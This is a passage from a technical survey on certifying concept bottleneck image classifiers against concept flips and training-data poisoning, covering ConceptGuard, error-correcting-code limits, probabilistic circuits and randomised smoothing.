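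ConceptGuard groups concepts by the meaning of their names. Lai and colleagues rewrote each CUB attribute as a short phrase, such as "Bill shape is dagger", converted the phrases into vectors, and clustered the vectors with a standard algorithm. An attacker who changes only annotations cannot affect this grouping.

Grouping by meaning could also help with ordinary concept errors. If all the wing colours are in one group, mistaking brown for black flips two concepts but can change only one vote. Clustering does not guarantee this, since "wing colour is brown" might be grouped with "eye colour is brown" instead. A group of only colours may also be worse at recognising species than a mixed one. Hammoudeh and Lowd recommend dividing the useful information equally among the groups. On CIFAR-10, spreading each group's pixels evenly across the image gave up to 15.6 percentage points more certified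 accuracy than choosing them at random.

ConceptGuard's theorem applies the same voting rule to triggers. A trigger cannot change the label if the number of concepts in it is at most half the lead in votes. The main experiments used four groups for CUB and six for AwA (photographs of 50 kinds of animal), so even a unanimous vote could certify at most two trigger concepts on CUB and three on AwA, but the triggers had 20 concepts on CUB and 17 on AwA. Lai and colleagues also tried up to ten groups, which could certify at most five concepts, and triggers as small as 12, so none of their reported attacks was small enough for the theorem to apply.

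The evidence for this protection is therefore only experimental. On CUB, with 5% of the training examples poisoned, the defence reduced the success rate of the basic attack from 44.7% to 11.6%, and that of a stronger version from 89.7% to 17.2%. The results varied erratically with the number of groups. With four groups on AwA, the basic attack succeeded 48.8% of the time, slightly more often than without the defence.

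The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that a trigger of three concepts can affect at most three groups. This is true of the concept values, but the attack also changes the class labels of the poisoned examples. Every group's predictor trains on those labels, so the poisoning can influence every vote. Hammoudeh and Lowd avoid this problem in their main theorem by assuming that the attacker doesn't change the training labels, and they analyse changed labels separately. ConceptGuard would need the same assumption, but the attack it defends against violates it. One could repair ConceptGuard's theorem by comparing the poisoned model with one trained on the same wrong labels but without the trigger, but the theorem would then not cover the harm that the wrong labels do by themselves.

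None of this applies to flips in the predicted concepts after training, because the predictors are then fixed and each flip affects only one vote, so the rule holds. With four groups, however, the rule can never certify a prediction against more than two flips. Lai and colleagues define certified accuracy but report only ordinary accuracy and attack success, so it is unknown how many predictions would have been certified against even two flips.

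When the concepts were split into groups, accuracy without an attack rose from 81.7% to 83.0% on CUB and from 90.5% to 91.3% on AwA. The four CUB predictors averaged 78.8% individually, so voting more than made up for their lower individual accuracy. But each group had its own image network, so this compares four networks with one, and combining several networks often improves accuracy even without splitting the concepts. The computation required grows roughly in proportion to the number of groups.

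### Counting flips inside each group

The voting rule is pessimistic because it assumes that one flip is always enough to change a group's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, drop this assumption for a related problem, in which an attacker changes class labels in the training data and each predictor trains on a separate part of the data. They calculate how many labels must change to switch each predictor's vote to each other class. They then find the combination of switches that changes the overall result with the fewest changed labels. This is a version of the knapsack problem and is quick to solve at this size.

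The same idea would work for concept flips if the group predictors were linear, because sorting gives the exact number of flips needed to switch each vote. In a two-class vote of 6 to 1, the rival class needs three more votes to win. If each of the six winning votes takes two flips to switch, changing the result takes six flips, and the certified radius is 5 instead of 2.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues also found, in experiments on several datasets, that a single model trained on all the data had much higher certified accuracy than a vote among models trained on parts of it. When the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, the single model still had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at the number of changed labels where the best vote had fallen to zero. They split training examples, not concepts, so the result may not apply to splitting concepts. But it is a reason to calculate the exact radius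 of a single linear label predictor before splitting it into groups, at least when the only concern is wrong concepts at test time.

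## The limit set by similar class descriptions

A better label predictor can stay correct under more flips, but similar class descriptions set a limit for every design. If two species have almost the same class description, a few flips turn one description into the other. A label predictor that gave the same label despite those flips would misclassify one of the two species.

### The ceiling

Suppose a label predictor labels two class descriptions, a and b, correctly, and both labels survive any r flips. Suppose also that a and b differ in 2r concepts or fewer. Start from a and change half of the differing concepts to their values in b. The new vector is at most r flips from a and at most r flips from b, so it would need both labels, which is impossible. The two descriptions must therefore differ in at least 2r + 1 concepts. If d is the Hamming distance between them, then

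r ≤ ⌊(d − 1) / 2⌋

A distance of 5 or 6 allows two flips, and a distance of 1 or 2 allows none.

One class can have a larger radius if the other has a smaller one, but the two radii can add up to at most d − 1. The same limit holds for any two predicted concept vectors with different labels. It doesn't depend on how the label predictor works or how the radius is proved, so it applies to linear models, networks, votes and smoothed classifiers. If a sampling method reports two radii that add up to more than d − 1, at least one of them is false.

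Here is an example with three classes and seven concepts:

| Class | Description | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1100100 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 0010100 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 1111011 | 5 | 6 | 0 |

A and B can each tolerate one flip. If A tolerated two, the vector 0000100 would have to get label A, but it is only one flip from B's description, so B would tolerate none. C can tolerate three flips while A and B still tolerate one each. But if every class must tolerate the same number of flips, that number is 1, however distinctive C is.

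### How far apart the bird species are

A flip budget of 4, about the average number of wrong concepts on ordinary CUB photographs, requires every pair of species to differ in at least nine of the 112 concepts. Anyone with the dataset can check this by comparing all 19,900 pairs, but there does not seem to be a published figure for the smallest difference. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) note in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that researchers measure progress on CUB by label and concept accuracy. They describe the class descriptions as unique, which guarantees only that every pair differs in at least one concept.

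If a share p of the species has some concept, two random species differ in it with a probability of about 2p(1 − p). Roughly a fifth of the entries in the class descriptions are 1s, and 2p(1 − p) is 0.32 when p is 0.2. Some concepts are more common than others, which can only lower the average probability. Two random species therefore differ on average in at most about 36 of the 112 concepts, a distance that would allow 17 flips. Similar sparrow species probably differ in far fewer concepts.

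Annotators' labels for an average photograph differ from the class description in nearly 20 concepts, so tolerating 17 flips would still not be enough. Tolerating 20 requires a distance of 41 between class descriptions. When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers directly on the annotators' labels, the best one identified only 37.5% of the birds. Annotation noise explains some of the errors, but the low accuracy suggests that the concept vectors of individual birds from different species overlap heavily.

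The limit may also be lower because Koh and colleagues dropped the rarest attributes. Removing an attribute never increases the distance between two class descriptions, and a rare attribute may be what distinguishes two similar species.

### Concepts as an error-correcting code

The limit comes from the theory of error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to messages so that a receiver can correct transmission errors. Dietterich and Bakiri (1995), in *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*, applied these codes to classification. They gave each class a binary codeword and trained one binary classifier per position. For a new input, the classifiers produce a string of bits, and the class with the nearest codeword becomes the label. If any two codewords differ in at least d positions, the label is right whenever at most ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋ bits are wrong.

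Their running example is recognising handwritten digits. One code has six positions with meanings a person would recognise, such as "contains a vertical line" or "contains a closed curve". The codewords for 4 and 5 differ only in "contains a curve open to the left", so one error can turn a 4 into a 5. Another code has 15 positions and a minimum distance of 7, so it corrects any three errors. But its positions have no natural meaning. For example, one indicates whether the digit is 0, 4, 5, 8 or 9.

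Dietterich and Bakiri remark that meaningful codes tend to have very small distances between codewords, because designers often add a position just to tell two classes apart, and those classes then differ only in that position. The same applies to concept vocabularies, which are meaningful codes. An engineer can choose codewords for digits to be far apart, but can't do this with descriptions of birds because they have to match the birds.

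### Labelling by the nearest description

Choosing the class with the nearest description reaches this limit. If the distance d between class descriptions is at least 2r + 1, then flipping r concepts in description a gives a vector that still differs from any other description b in at least r + 1 concepts, so a is still the nearest.

With hard concepts, this rule is a linear label predictor, so sorting the flips gives its exact radius at any predicted vector. A flip changes the difference in distance between two descriptions by 2 if they differ in that concept, and by 0 otherwise. If the predicted vector is D_y flips from the chosen description and D_t from a rival, the chosen description remains closer after any ⌊(D_t − D_y − 1)/2⌋ flips. For example, a vector 4 flips from the chosen description and 11 from the nearest rival has a certified radius of 3.

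*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* uses a learned version of this rule. The model learns one binary prototype per class and predicts the class whose prototype is closest to the soft concept scores, measured by the sum of absolute differences. It is slightly less accurate than logistic regression, with 76.0% against 76.5% on CUB, 64.8% against 66.3% on a dataset of skin lesions, and 99.0% against 99.2% on RIVAL-10.

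To test the effect of concept errors, the researchers randomly selected up to 50% of the concepts in each test image and moved each score to a random value on the other side of 0.5. They repeated this 100 times. The prototype model was consistently more accurate than logistic regression, especially at moderate and high noise, probably because it weights every concept equally, whereas logistic regression can give a few concepts large weights. Because the errors were random, the test does not show how many worst-case flips either model can withstand. Training also favored prototypes with few 1s, which may have reduced robustness, since two prototypes with five 1s each can differ in at most ten concepts.

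The prototype model can also return the set of classes whose prototypes lie within a threshold distance, which may be empty. The researchers set the threshold so that this set should contain the true class 95% of the time. On CUB, the set was empty for 53.3% of the photographs, so it contained the true species at most 46.7% of the time. The 95% guarantee holds only if the photographs used to set the threshold resemble the test photographs, which was evidently not the case here.

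### Neural probabilistic circuits

*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2025) builds nearest descriptions into a probabilistic model. The model's concepts are attributes with several possible values, such as the colour or shape of a traffic sign, so mistaking red for blue counts as one error instead of two flips.

A neural network reads the image x and gives a probability for each value of each attribute. A probabilistic circuit, which is a network of sums and products that represents a joint probability distribution, then gives the probability of each class for every combination of attribute values. The model averages over all the combinations:

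P(y | x) = Σₐ P(a₁ | x) × … × P(a_K | x) × P(y | a)

Here a = (a₁, …, a_K) is one combination of values for the K attributes.

Chen and Zhao prove that an attack on the image can change the class probabilities by at most the sum of the changes in the attribute distributions. They measure change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. If an attack moves the colour distribution by 0.10 and the shape distribution by 0.05, the class distribution moves by at most 0.15. Each class's probability then changes by at most 0.15, so a class that leads every other class by more than 0.30 remains the most probable.

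Chen and Zhao conclude that adding a probabilistic circuit does not reduce robustness. But their proof requires only that the class probabilities sum to 1 for every combination of attributes, so any label predictor that outputs probabilities would have the same guarantee if the model averaged over combinations in this way. The bound also gives no protection when a prediction flips completely. If the network's predicted probability of red falls from 1 to 0 and that of blue rises from 0 to 1, the colour distribution moves by 1, and the bound allows the class probabilities to change completely.

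### The robust version

To handle complete flips, Chen and Zhao change how the model combines the two parts, without retraining either. They assign each attribute combination common in the data to its most likely class. The smallest Hamming distance between common combinations from different classes is d, and the radius is r = ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋. Each class's neighbourhood contains its own common combinations and all the rare ones within r flips of them. No two neighbourhoods overlap, for the same reason that two classes at distance d can both tolerate r flips.

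The robust model then scores class y by

Σ_z P(a is in the neighbourhood of z | x) × Σ_{v in V_z} P(y | v)

where z runs over all classes and V_z is the set of common combinations for class z. Dividing by the total over all classes turns the scores into probabilities.

In their example, a no-entry sign is red and round with a slash, and an attack makes the network predict that it is blue. The original model looks up a blue, round sign with a slash, which the circuit may not map to "no entry". Because this combination is in the neighbourhood of "no entry", the robust model uses the circuit's output for the red sign instead.

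If the network is certain of every attribute, this gives an exact guarantee. When the vector starts at a common combination, misreading r or fewer attributes leaves it in the same neighbourhood, so the class scores do not change. The rule therefore reaches the upper limit for the closest pair of classes.

The evidence for an improvement is weaker when the attribute predictions are uncertain. Chen and Zhao compare the two models assuming that the attribute network is randomised and satisfies ε-differential privacy, which here means that an attack can change the probability of any attribute value by at most a factor of e^ε. They prove that the class distribution changes by at most α = e^(Kε) − 1 in the robust model. Their bound for the original model is α times half the number of attribute combinations, which is 50,000α when the attributes are five digits.

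The theorem does not prove that the robust model is more robust, because it compares two upper bounds, and the one for the original model is far looser than it needs to be. Under the same assumption, the probability of each combination changes by at most α times its initial value. The initial values sum to 1, so the total variation distance is at most α/2, which is less than the bound for the robust model. Chen and Zhao give an example in which both of their bounds are exact, but it requires every combination's probability to change by α. The privacy assumption allows a change that large only for a combination with an initial probability of 1.

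### Digits and traffic signs

The experiments show a clear advantage, but they use datasets that Chen and Zhao built to have large distances between classes. In MNIST-Add5, each image shows five handwritten digits and the label is their sum. Only ten of the 100,000 possible digit sequences occur, and any two of them differ in all five positions, so each digit identifies the whole sequence. The minimum distance is 5, which gives a radius of 2.

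Both models were more than 99% accurate on unaltered images. Chen and Zhao then attacked one digit at a time. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.11, accuracy fell below 40% for both the original model and ordinary concept bottleneck models, but stayed above 80% for the robust model.

The advantage depended on the radius, as the theory predicts. With two digits attacked, the robust model's accuracy was up to 37% higher than that of the best alternative, but the gap tended to shrink when the attack targeted more than two. Among the values of r that Chen and Zhao tried, accuracy under attack was highest at 2, the value their formula gives. At r = 5, every neighbourhood contained every sequence, so the model's output did not depend on the image. Attacks then had no effect, but accuracy was only 29.9%.

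In the full German traffic sign collection, some signs differ in only one of the four attributes (colour, shape, symbol and text), so the radius is 0. To get a distance of 3 between classes, Chen and Zhao kept 29 types of sign and merged them into four classes. This raised the radius to 1, but it put all eight speed limits, from 20 to 120, in one class, so the model could no longer distinguish between them.

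Even with this radius, the robust model did no better than the original on the signs, because an attack on one attribute also damaged the predictions of others. Chen and Zhao call this attack propagation. Every diamond-shaped sign in the dataset is white, so the network can use shape to predict colour, and an attack on one can disturb both. Two misread attributes exceed a radius of 1. Training on images in which a randomly chosen attribute was under attack reduced the propagation and made both models more accurate under attack.

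### Whether more concepts would help

The simplest way to increase the distances is to repeat attributes, which Chen and Zhao describe as a naive option. If every concept appears three times, a distance of 3 becomes 9 and the certified radius rises from 1 to 4. But if all three copies come from the same prediction, each mistake flips all three, so the model still tolerates only one.

New concepts can help if they separate the closest classes. Each one adds at most 1 to the distance between two species, so raising the ceiling by one flip takes two new concepts that separate them. A concept that distinguishes gulls from hummingbirds doesn't increase the distance between two sparrows, but it can still be wrong and use up part of the flip budget. At an error rate of 3.4% per concept, at least 7% of the new concepts must separate the closest pair for the ceiling to rise faster than the expected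 number of errors. At 14.7%, the error rate measured against labels for individual photographs, about 29% must do so.

Concepts that separate similar species may also be harder to predict. In *The Role of Codeword-to-Class Assignments in Error-Correcting Codes*, Evron, Onn and colleagues (2023) tried all 3.6 million ways of assigning fixed sets of codewords to ten classes. With one short code for handwritten digits, accuracy ranged from about 77% to 88.5%. Assignments that gave similar classes similar codewords did better because the binary classifiers had easier tasks. Similar birds have similar class descriptions, so the property that makes concepts easy to learn also keeps the limit on certified robustness low.

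Removing concepts is sometimes better than adding them. Xu, Tsang and Liu (2019), in *Improving Generalization via Attribute Selection on Out-of-the-box Data*, treat attributes as an error-correcting code for recognising classes that were absent from the training images. They found that a selected subset of attributes can give better accuracy than the full set, since some attributes are hard to predict or barely distinguish the classes. However, removing attributes cannot raise the limit set by similar class descriptions.

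The benefit of larger distances also depends on whether errors occur together. Kumoi, Yagi and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliability Function of Error-Correcting Output Codes with Noisy Binary Classifiers*, analyse codes whose binary classifiers have random errors in their predicted log-odds. With M classes and independent errors, they prove under some conditions that the error rate exceeds the best possible one by at most

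(M − 1) × e^(−κd)

where d is the minimum distance and κ is larger when the classifiers are less noisy. The bound falls exponentially with distance. For 200 species, κd has to exceed about 5.3 before the bound drops below 1.

If part of the noise belongs to a class and affects every classifier that groups that class with the positive examples, the benefit has a limit. Kumoi and colleagues prove that what they call the effective distance then stays below a fixed value, however long the code is. In their tests on up to 12 classes from CIFAR-100, a code with 2.5 to 4.5 times the distance of another had an error rate 0.2 percentage points higher. Very short distances were still harmful. With 256 classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, a code with a minimum distance of 1 had an error rate of 87.1%, compared with 12.8% for a code with a distance of 508.

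Concept predictors trained on class descriptions are likely to make such shared errors. Saralajew and colleagues trained a model that scores each concept from a small patch of the photograph, which let them see which parts of the bird it used. It mostly used the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1, while blurring another part lowered the scores of that part's concepts by only 0.135. If the head is hidden or looks like another species', predictions for concepts all over the bird can be wrong at once. Adding wing and tail concepts would increase the distances between class descriptions, but the model could mispredict those concepts along with the rest.

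## Randomised smoothing over concept flips

Sorting the flips works for linear label predictors, and enumeration works when there are few concepts. Randomised smoothing works for any label predictor and any number of concepts because it uses only the predictor's output labels. Its certificate applies to the result of a vote over the labels predicted from randomly altered copies of the concept predictions, not to the original label predictor.

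*Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) works out the mathematics of randomised smoothing for discrete features such as black-and-white pixels. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) generalises it to any function with a yes-or-no output, even a whole training procedure. Zhang and colleagues then applied it to concept flips. In their method, an image generator turns each altered concept vector into a new image, which a classifier then labels. The steps are the same, and easier to follow, if the label predictor reads the altered concepts directly.

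### Taking the vote

The original label predictor f is the base classifier. For a predicted concept vector c, the method does the following:

1. Copy c and flip each of its K concepts independently with probability ρ.
2. Run f on the copy and record the label.
3. Repeat this N times and return the most frequent label.

The vote share p of a label is the probability that f gives this label to a random copy. The smoothed classifier returns the label with the largest vote share. The N samples give only an estimate of each vote share.

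With 112 concepts and ρ = 0.05, each copy has 5.6 flips on average, and only about 0.3% of copies have none. A label that wins nearly all the votes is therefore predicted under many random combinations of flips. But a certificate has to cover the worst combination, so the proof must relate the votes at c to the votes at another vector c′.

### How votes at two vectors are related

Suppose c and c′ differ only in "striped chest", which is 1 in c and 0 in c′. At ρ = 0.10, a random copy of c has a striped chest 90% of the time, and a random copy of c′ has one 10% of the time. The noise affects all the other concepts in the same way, so c is nine times as likely as c′ to produce any given vector with a striped chest. The reverse holds for vectors without one. Since the frequency of each copy differs by a factor of only nine between c and c′, the difference between their votes is limited.

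Now let c and c′ differ in d concepts. The other K − d concepts again make no difference. Take any copy and let m be the number of those d concepts in which it differs from c. It then differs from c′ in the other d − m. The probability of getting a copy with a given m is

P_m = C(d, m) ρᵐ (1 − ρ)ᵈ⁻ᵐ when the noise starts from c, and

Q_m = C(d, m) ρᵈ⁻ᵐ (1 − ρ)ᵐ when it starts from c′,

where C(d, m) is the number of ways to choose m concepts out of d. The likelihood ratio is

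Q_m / P_m = (ρ / (1 − ρ))ᵈ⁻²ᵐ

and it is the same for every copy with the same m.

Suppose the winning label has vote share p at c. We don't know which copies produced those votes, so the proof assumes the worst case, where they come from copies that are common around c and rare around c′. To find the smallest share the label could have at c′, we sort the groups of copies by Q_m / P_m in increasing order, starting with m = 0 when ρ is below 0.5. We then add up the P_m values until they reach p, using only a fraction of the last group if necessary. The smallest share, written L_d(p), is the sum of the Q_m values for the same groups, with the same fraction of the last one.

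L_d is called a transfer function because it converts a vote share at one vector into a guaranteed vote share at another. The sorting rule comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics, by which the best test for telling two hypotheses apart ranks outcomes by their likelihood ratio.

The same reasoning gives the largest share a rival could reach. If the rival has a share b at c, its share at c′ is at most U_d(b) = 1 − L_d(1 − b). The label is safe at distance d if

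L_d(p) > U_d(b)

for the strongest rival. If all the remaining votes might belong to one rival, then b = 1 − p, and the condition becomes L_d(p) > 1/2.

This condition covers vectors exactly d flips away, so the search tests d = 1, 2, and so on, and stops at the first failure. The certified radius is the last d that passed.

L_d(p) depends only on d, ρ and p, not on the number of concepts or which ones differ, so the same list of thresholds works for every photograph. Lee and colleagues' original calculation grouped the copies more finely and took about four days per threshold for large colour photographs. In *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020) noticed that only the d differing positions matter. Their version therefore needs only d + 1 groups and takes milliseconds.

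### How many votes a certificate needs

For a single flip, the threshold follows directly from the striped-chest example. The other labels have a combined share of 1 − p. In the worst case, all those votes come from copies without a striped chest, which become (1 − ρ)/ρ times as common when the noise starts from c′. The winning label keeps its majority if

(1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ < 1/2, or p > 1 − ρ / (2(1 − ρ)).

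The same calculation for more flips gives these minimum vote shares when all other votes may go to one rival:

| Flips to certify | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.10 | ρ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4% | 94.4% | 87.5% |
| 2 | 99.86% | 99.38% | 96.9% |
| 3 | 99.993% | 99.93% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 99.9996% | 99.992% | 99.3% |

For all but the last entry in the right-hand column, the threshold is 1 − ½(ρ/(1 − ρ))ᵈ. At ρ = 0.05, each extra flip divides the number of dissenting votes allowed by 19. A higher ρ lowers the thresholds, but it also makes it harder for any label to win that many votes.

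The thresholds fall if the other votes are spread over several classes. Suppose the top label has 93% of the votes at ρ = 0.10 and no rival has more than 2%. One flip could reduce the top label to 37%, but it could raise a rival to at most 18%, so the label is safe even though 93% is below the two-class threshold. This helps when the classes are 200 bird species, unless the dissenting votes all go to one similar species.

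### Smoothing the six-concept example

In the earlier example with six concepts, the predicted class leads by 3.2. Flipping each concept on its own changes the lead by −2.0, −1.5, −1.0, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. The base classifier gives the rival label to 20 of the 64 possible vectors. At ρ = 0.10, the noise produces one of those 20 vectors with probability 0.0109. The predicted label therefore has an exact vote share of 0.9891.

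For one flip, the first group has P = 0.9 and Q = 0.1, and the second has P = 0.1 and Q = 0.9. The first group accounts for 0.9 of the original vote share and contributes 0.1 to the new share. The remaining 0.0891 comes from the second group and is multiplied by 0.9/0.1 = 9, which contributes 0.8019. The guaranteed share is therefore L₁ = 0.1 + 0.8019 = 0.9019, well above one half.

For two flips, the P values are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, and the Q values are the same numbers in reverse. The first group now contributes only 0.01. The remaining 0.1791 of the vote share fits inside the middle group, which is equally likely from both vectors, so it stays at 0.1791. The guaranteed share is L₂ = 0.1891, which is below one half, so the certified radius is 1.

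The worst case is close to what actually happens here. Flipping the most influential concept leaves the label with 90.3% of the votes, and flipping the two most influential leaves it with 24.7%. The smoothed classifier changes its label after those two flips, so its true radius is also 1, the same as the base classifier's.

### Estimating the vote share

With many concepts, there are too many vectors to list them all and compute the exact vote share, so the method counts votes in a random sample. If a label gets 970 of 1,000 votes, its true share might be 96% or 98%, so the certificate has to use a cautious estimate.

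The usual lower bound on the vote share is the Clopper–Pearson bound. It is the share p at which a count at least as high as the observed one has a small chosen probability. If all N votes agree, that probability is pᴺ. Setting it to 0.0025 with N = 1,000 gives p = 0.9940, so the lower bound is only 99.4% even when the vote is unanimous.

Zhang and colleagues compute a lower and an upper bound for each of the C classes. To keep the total chance of an error at or below α, they allow each of the 2C bounds an error probability of α/(2C). For α = 0.05 and ten classes, this is the 0.0025 used above. They then tighten the bounds using the fact that the shares must sum to 1. For example, if the top label has at least 94%, no other label can have more than 6%.

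Bojchevski and colleagues use 1,000 samples to choose the label and a separate set of up to a million to estimate its share of the predictions. Using one set for both could overestimate that share, because the chosen label may be overrepresented in that set by chance. Zhang and colleagues can use a single set because their bounds hold for all classes at once.

The classifier abstains if the top label's lower bound does not exceed the runner-up's upper bound. With ten classes, 1,000 samples and all other votes going to the runner-up, the top label needs about 545 votes to avoid abstention and about 965 to certify robustness to one flip at ρ = 0.10. Between those counts, the classifier returns a label with a certified radius of 0.

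The number of samples also limits the radius, however robust the model is. These are the largest radii that a unanimous vote of 1,000 samples can certify at 95% confidence:

| Number of classes | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.10 | ρ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Zhang and colleagues use 1,000 samples, and the average radius they report for RIVAL-10 at ρ = 0.05 is exactly 1, the most that this number of samples allows. Certifying two flips at that noise level with ten classes would take about 4,300 samples, all in agreement. Three flips would take about 82,000, and four about 1.6 million. A small label predictor can process that many concept vectors quickly, but generating and classifying 1.6 million images for each certificate would take far more computation.

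### Exact vote shares without sampling

With only 15 concepts, the full table of 32,768 labels makes sampling unnecessary. The computation of vote shares for one class starts with a 1 for each vector that has that label and a 0 for every other vector. For each concept in turn, it replaces every vector's number with (1 − ρ) times itself plus ρ times the number of the vector with that concept flipped. After 15 rounds, or about half a million small updates, the table holds the exact vote share at every vector.

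The smoothed label at every vector is then known, and a search of the neighbouring vectors gives the smoothed classifier's exact radius. This requires no confidence bounds or transfer function, and the classifier abstains only on exact ties. However, the same table of labels already gives the base classifier's exact radius, so smoothing is worthwhile only if it makes the classifier more accurate or more robust.

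This shortcut is less attractive when each vector has to be turned into an image, as in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Their generator uses soft scores that differ from input to input, so each input would need its own table of 32,768 images, about 33 times their 1,000 samples.

Decision trees also allow an exact calculation, which Lee and colleagues carry out from the leaves upwards. At each node, the vote share is (1 − ρ) times the share of the branch that matches the input, plus ρ times the share of the other branch. They require each feature to appear at most once in the tree, which also lets them find the worst set of flips exactly.

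### More noise, less accuracy

Increasing ρ makes each vote matter less and usually allows larger radii, but it also erases information. The six-concept example shows both effects. These vote shares are exact, and the radii come from the transfer function:

| ρ | Vote share of the predicted label | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.7% | 1 |
| 0.10 | 98.9% | 1 |
| 0.20 | 95.4% | 1 |
| 0.30 | 89.1% | 1 |
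| 0.35 | 85.0% | 3 |
| 0.40 | 80.2% | 4 |
| 0.50 | 68.8% | 6 |

At ρ = 0.35, the smoothed classifier has a certified radius of 3, so it keeps its label when the two most influential concepts flip. The base classifier switches to the rival label. If the flips were errors, keeping the label is correct. But if the flipped vector is the class description of the rival species, the smoothed classifier mislabels every typical member of that species.

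At ρ = 0.5, each concept in a noisy copy is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever its original value. All 64 concept vectors then produce the same distribution of copies, so they get the same label. The certificate correctly covers any number of flips, because the label no longer depends on the input. A large certified radius is therefore informative only alongside the accuracy at the same ρ.

How quickly performance falls as ρ rises depends on the task. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the generator drew birds from ten concepts, and an ordinary image classifier labelled the results. The smoothed classifier agreed with the reference label on all 400 images at ρ = 0.05. Agreement fell to 75.3% at ρ = 0.10, 28.8% at ρ = 0.20 and 12.5% at ρ = 0.30, with abstentions counted as disagreement. The reference labels were predictions on the unaltered images, so these figures measure consistency,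 not correctness. On RIVAL-10 with 27 or 36 concepts, agreement stayed at 100% for every ρ up to 0.20. RIVAL-10 has only ten classes, which are easy to distinguish, so it tolerates much more noise than the bird task with its 200 species.

Training the base classifier on noisy inputs can make smoothing work better. Lee and colleagues train with the same noise that they later use for voting, and Bojchevski and colleagues found that this consistently certified more predictions than training on clean inputs. This would be easy for a concept bottleneck model, since flipping annotated concepts at random while training the label predictor adds almost no computation. Without these flips, an independently trained label predictor sees only clean annotations during training, but nearly every vote in smoothing comes from a vector with several wrong concepts.

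### How pessimistic the worst case is

The transfer function L_d(p) gives the best guarantee possible from the vote share alone, because a classifier could have the same vote share and perform exactly as badly as the function allows. The classifier in use usually performs better.

Lee and colleagues measured the difference between certified and true robust accuracy on handwritten digits reduced to black and white pixels. They smoothed a neural network and found its true robust accuracy by checking every possible change of one or two pixels. With one changed pixel, the certified accuracy was 92.1% and the true robust accuracy was 95.4%. With two, the figures were 77.4% and 92.6%, so about one in six robust predictions were not certified.

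For smoothed decision trees on molecular data, the guaranteed vote share differed from the exact worst-case share by an average of 0.358 for one flip and 0.402 for two. Gaps that large can easily determine whether a share is above or below one half, so knowing the structure of the base classifier is very valuable. If a label predictor is a small tree or a linear function, an exact method will usually certify more than a method that treats it as a black box.

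Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, argue that the problem lies in the certificates, not in smoothing itself. Standard certificates use the same noise for voting and for gathering information about the classifier. They propose keeping the voting noise fixed and also measuring vote shares under several other noise distributions. These measurements rule out many of the hypothetical worst-case classifiers that the certificate would otherwise have to allow for, and accuracy stays the same because the vote does not change. For continuous noise, they prove that enough measurements can bring the certificate arbitrarily close to the true robustness. In general, the number of measurements needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so this result is mainly theoretical. Trying a few extra flip probabilities on concepts would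 take little compute, though it is unclear how much they would help.

Looser certificates also exist. Rosenfeld and colleagues use a formula that needs no sorting. For flip probability ρ, it certifies r flips if

r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2ρ) log(ρ/(1 − ρ))).

For the six-concept example at ρ = 0.10, the right-hand side is 0.89, so the formula certifies no flips, while the transfer function certifies one. Certifying one flip with the formula would take a vote share of about 99.25% instead of 94.4%.

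Rosenfeld and colleagues needed a formula because they smoothed over all the labels in a training set, which is much larger than a concept vector. They imagine flipping each label at random, training a classifier on the result, and letting all such classifiers vote. The certificate guarantees that a prediction would be the same if an attacker had changed up to a certain number of training labels. For linear classifiers, they bound the vote share mathematically, so they never train the separate classifiers and the guarantee is deterministic. In telling dogs from fish, their method had a certified accuracy of 81.3% against an attacker who could reduce an undefended classifier's accuracy to below 1%.

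The same argument would also cover wrong concept annotations in the training data, which certificates on predicted concepts do not cover. But it would require training a deep concept predictor thousands of times, which is impractical, and the shortcut that avoids this retraining works only for linear models.

### Different noise for present and absent concepts

A typical CUB class description has about 22 concepts present and 90 absent. At ρ = 0.10, the noise removes about two of the bird's real attributes and adds about nine false ones. Most of the damage therefore comes from flipping absent concepts, because there are more of them.

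Bojchevski and colleagues solve this problem with two flip probabilities, p₋ for changing a 1 to a 0 and p₊ for changing a 0 to a 1. With p₋ = 0.6 and p₊ = 0.01, the bird would lose about 13 of its 22 attributes and gain about one false attribute. Some base classifiers handle missing information much better than false information.

The certificate then has separate budgets for added and removed concepts. For r_a additions and r_d removals, there are r_a + r_d + 1 groups of copies, and the same sorting argument applies. A certificate for any r flips must hold for every split of r between additions and removals. The smoothed classifier now ignores its input whenever p₊ + p₋ = 1, which includes the case ρ = 0.5.

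The researchers tested the method on a network that classifies scientific papers by the words in them. Fewer than 2% of the word features were 1s. The table gives the average certified radius when the only changes are removals or only additions:

| Noise | Removals | Additions |
|---|---|---|
| p₋ = p₊ = 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| p₋ = 0.6, p₊ = 0.01 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| p₋ = 0.8, p₊ = 0.01 | 12.65 | 4.94 |
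| p₋ = 0.8, p₊ = 0 | 18.66 | 2.14 |

Concept vectors are less sparse than these word lists, so the gain would probably be smaller. The larger radii are also mostly for removals. If a concept predictor tends to miss attributes, the true vector has more 1s than the predicted one. Recovering it then means adding concepts, so the smaller radius in the right-hand column is the relevant one.

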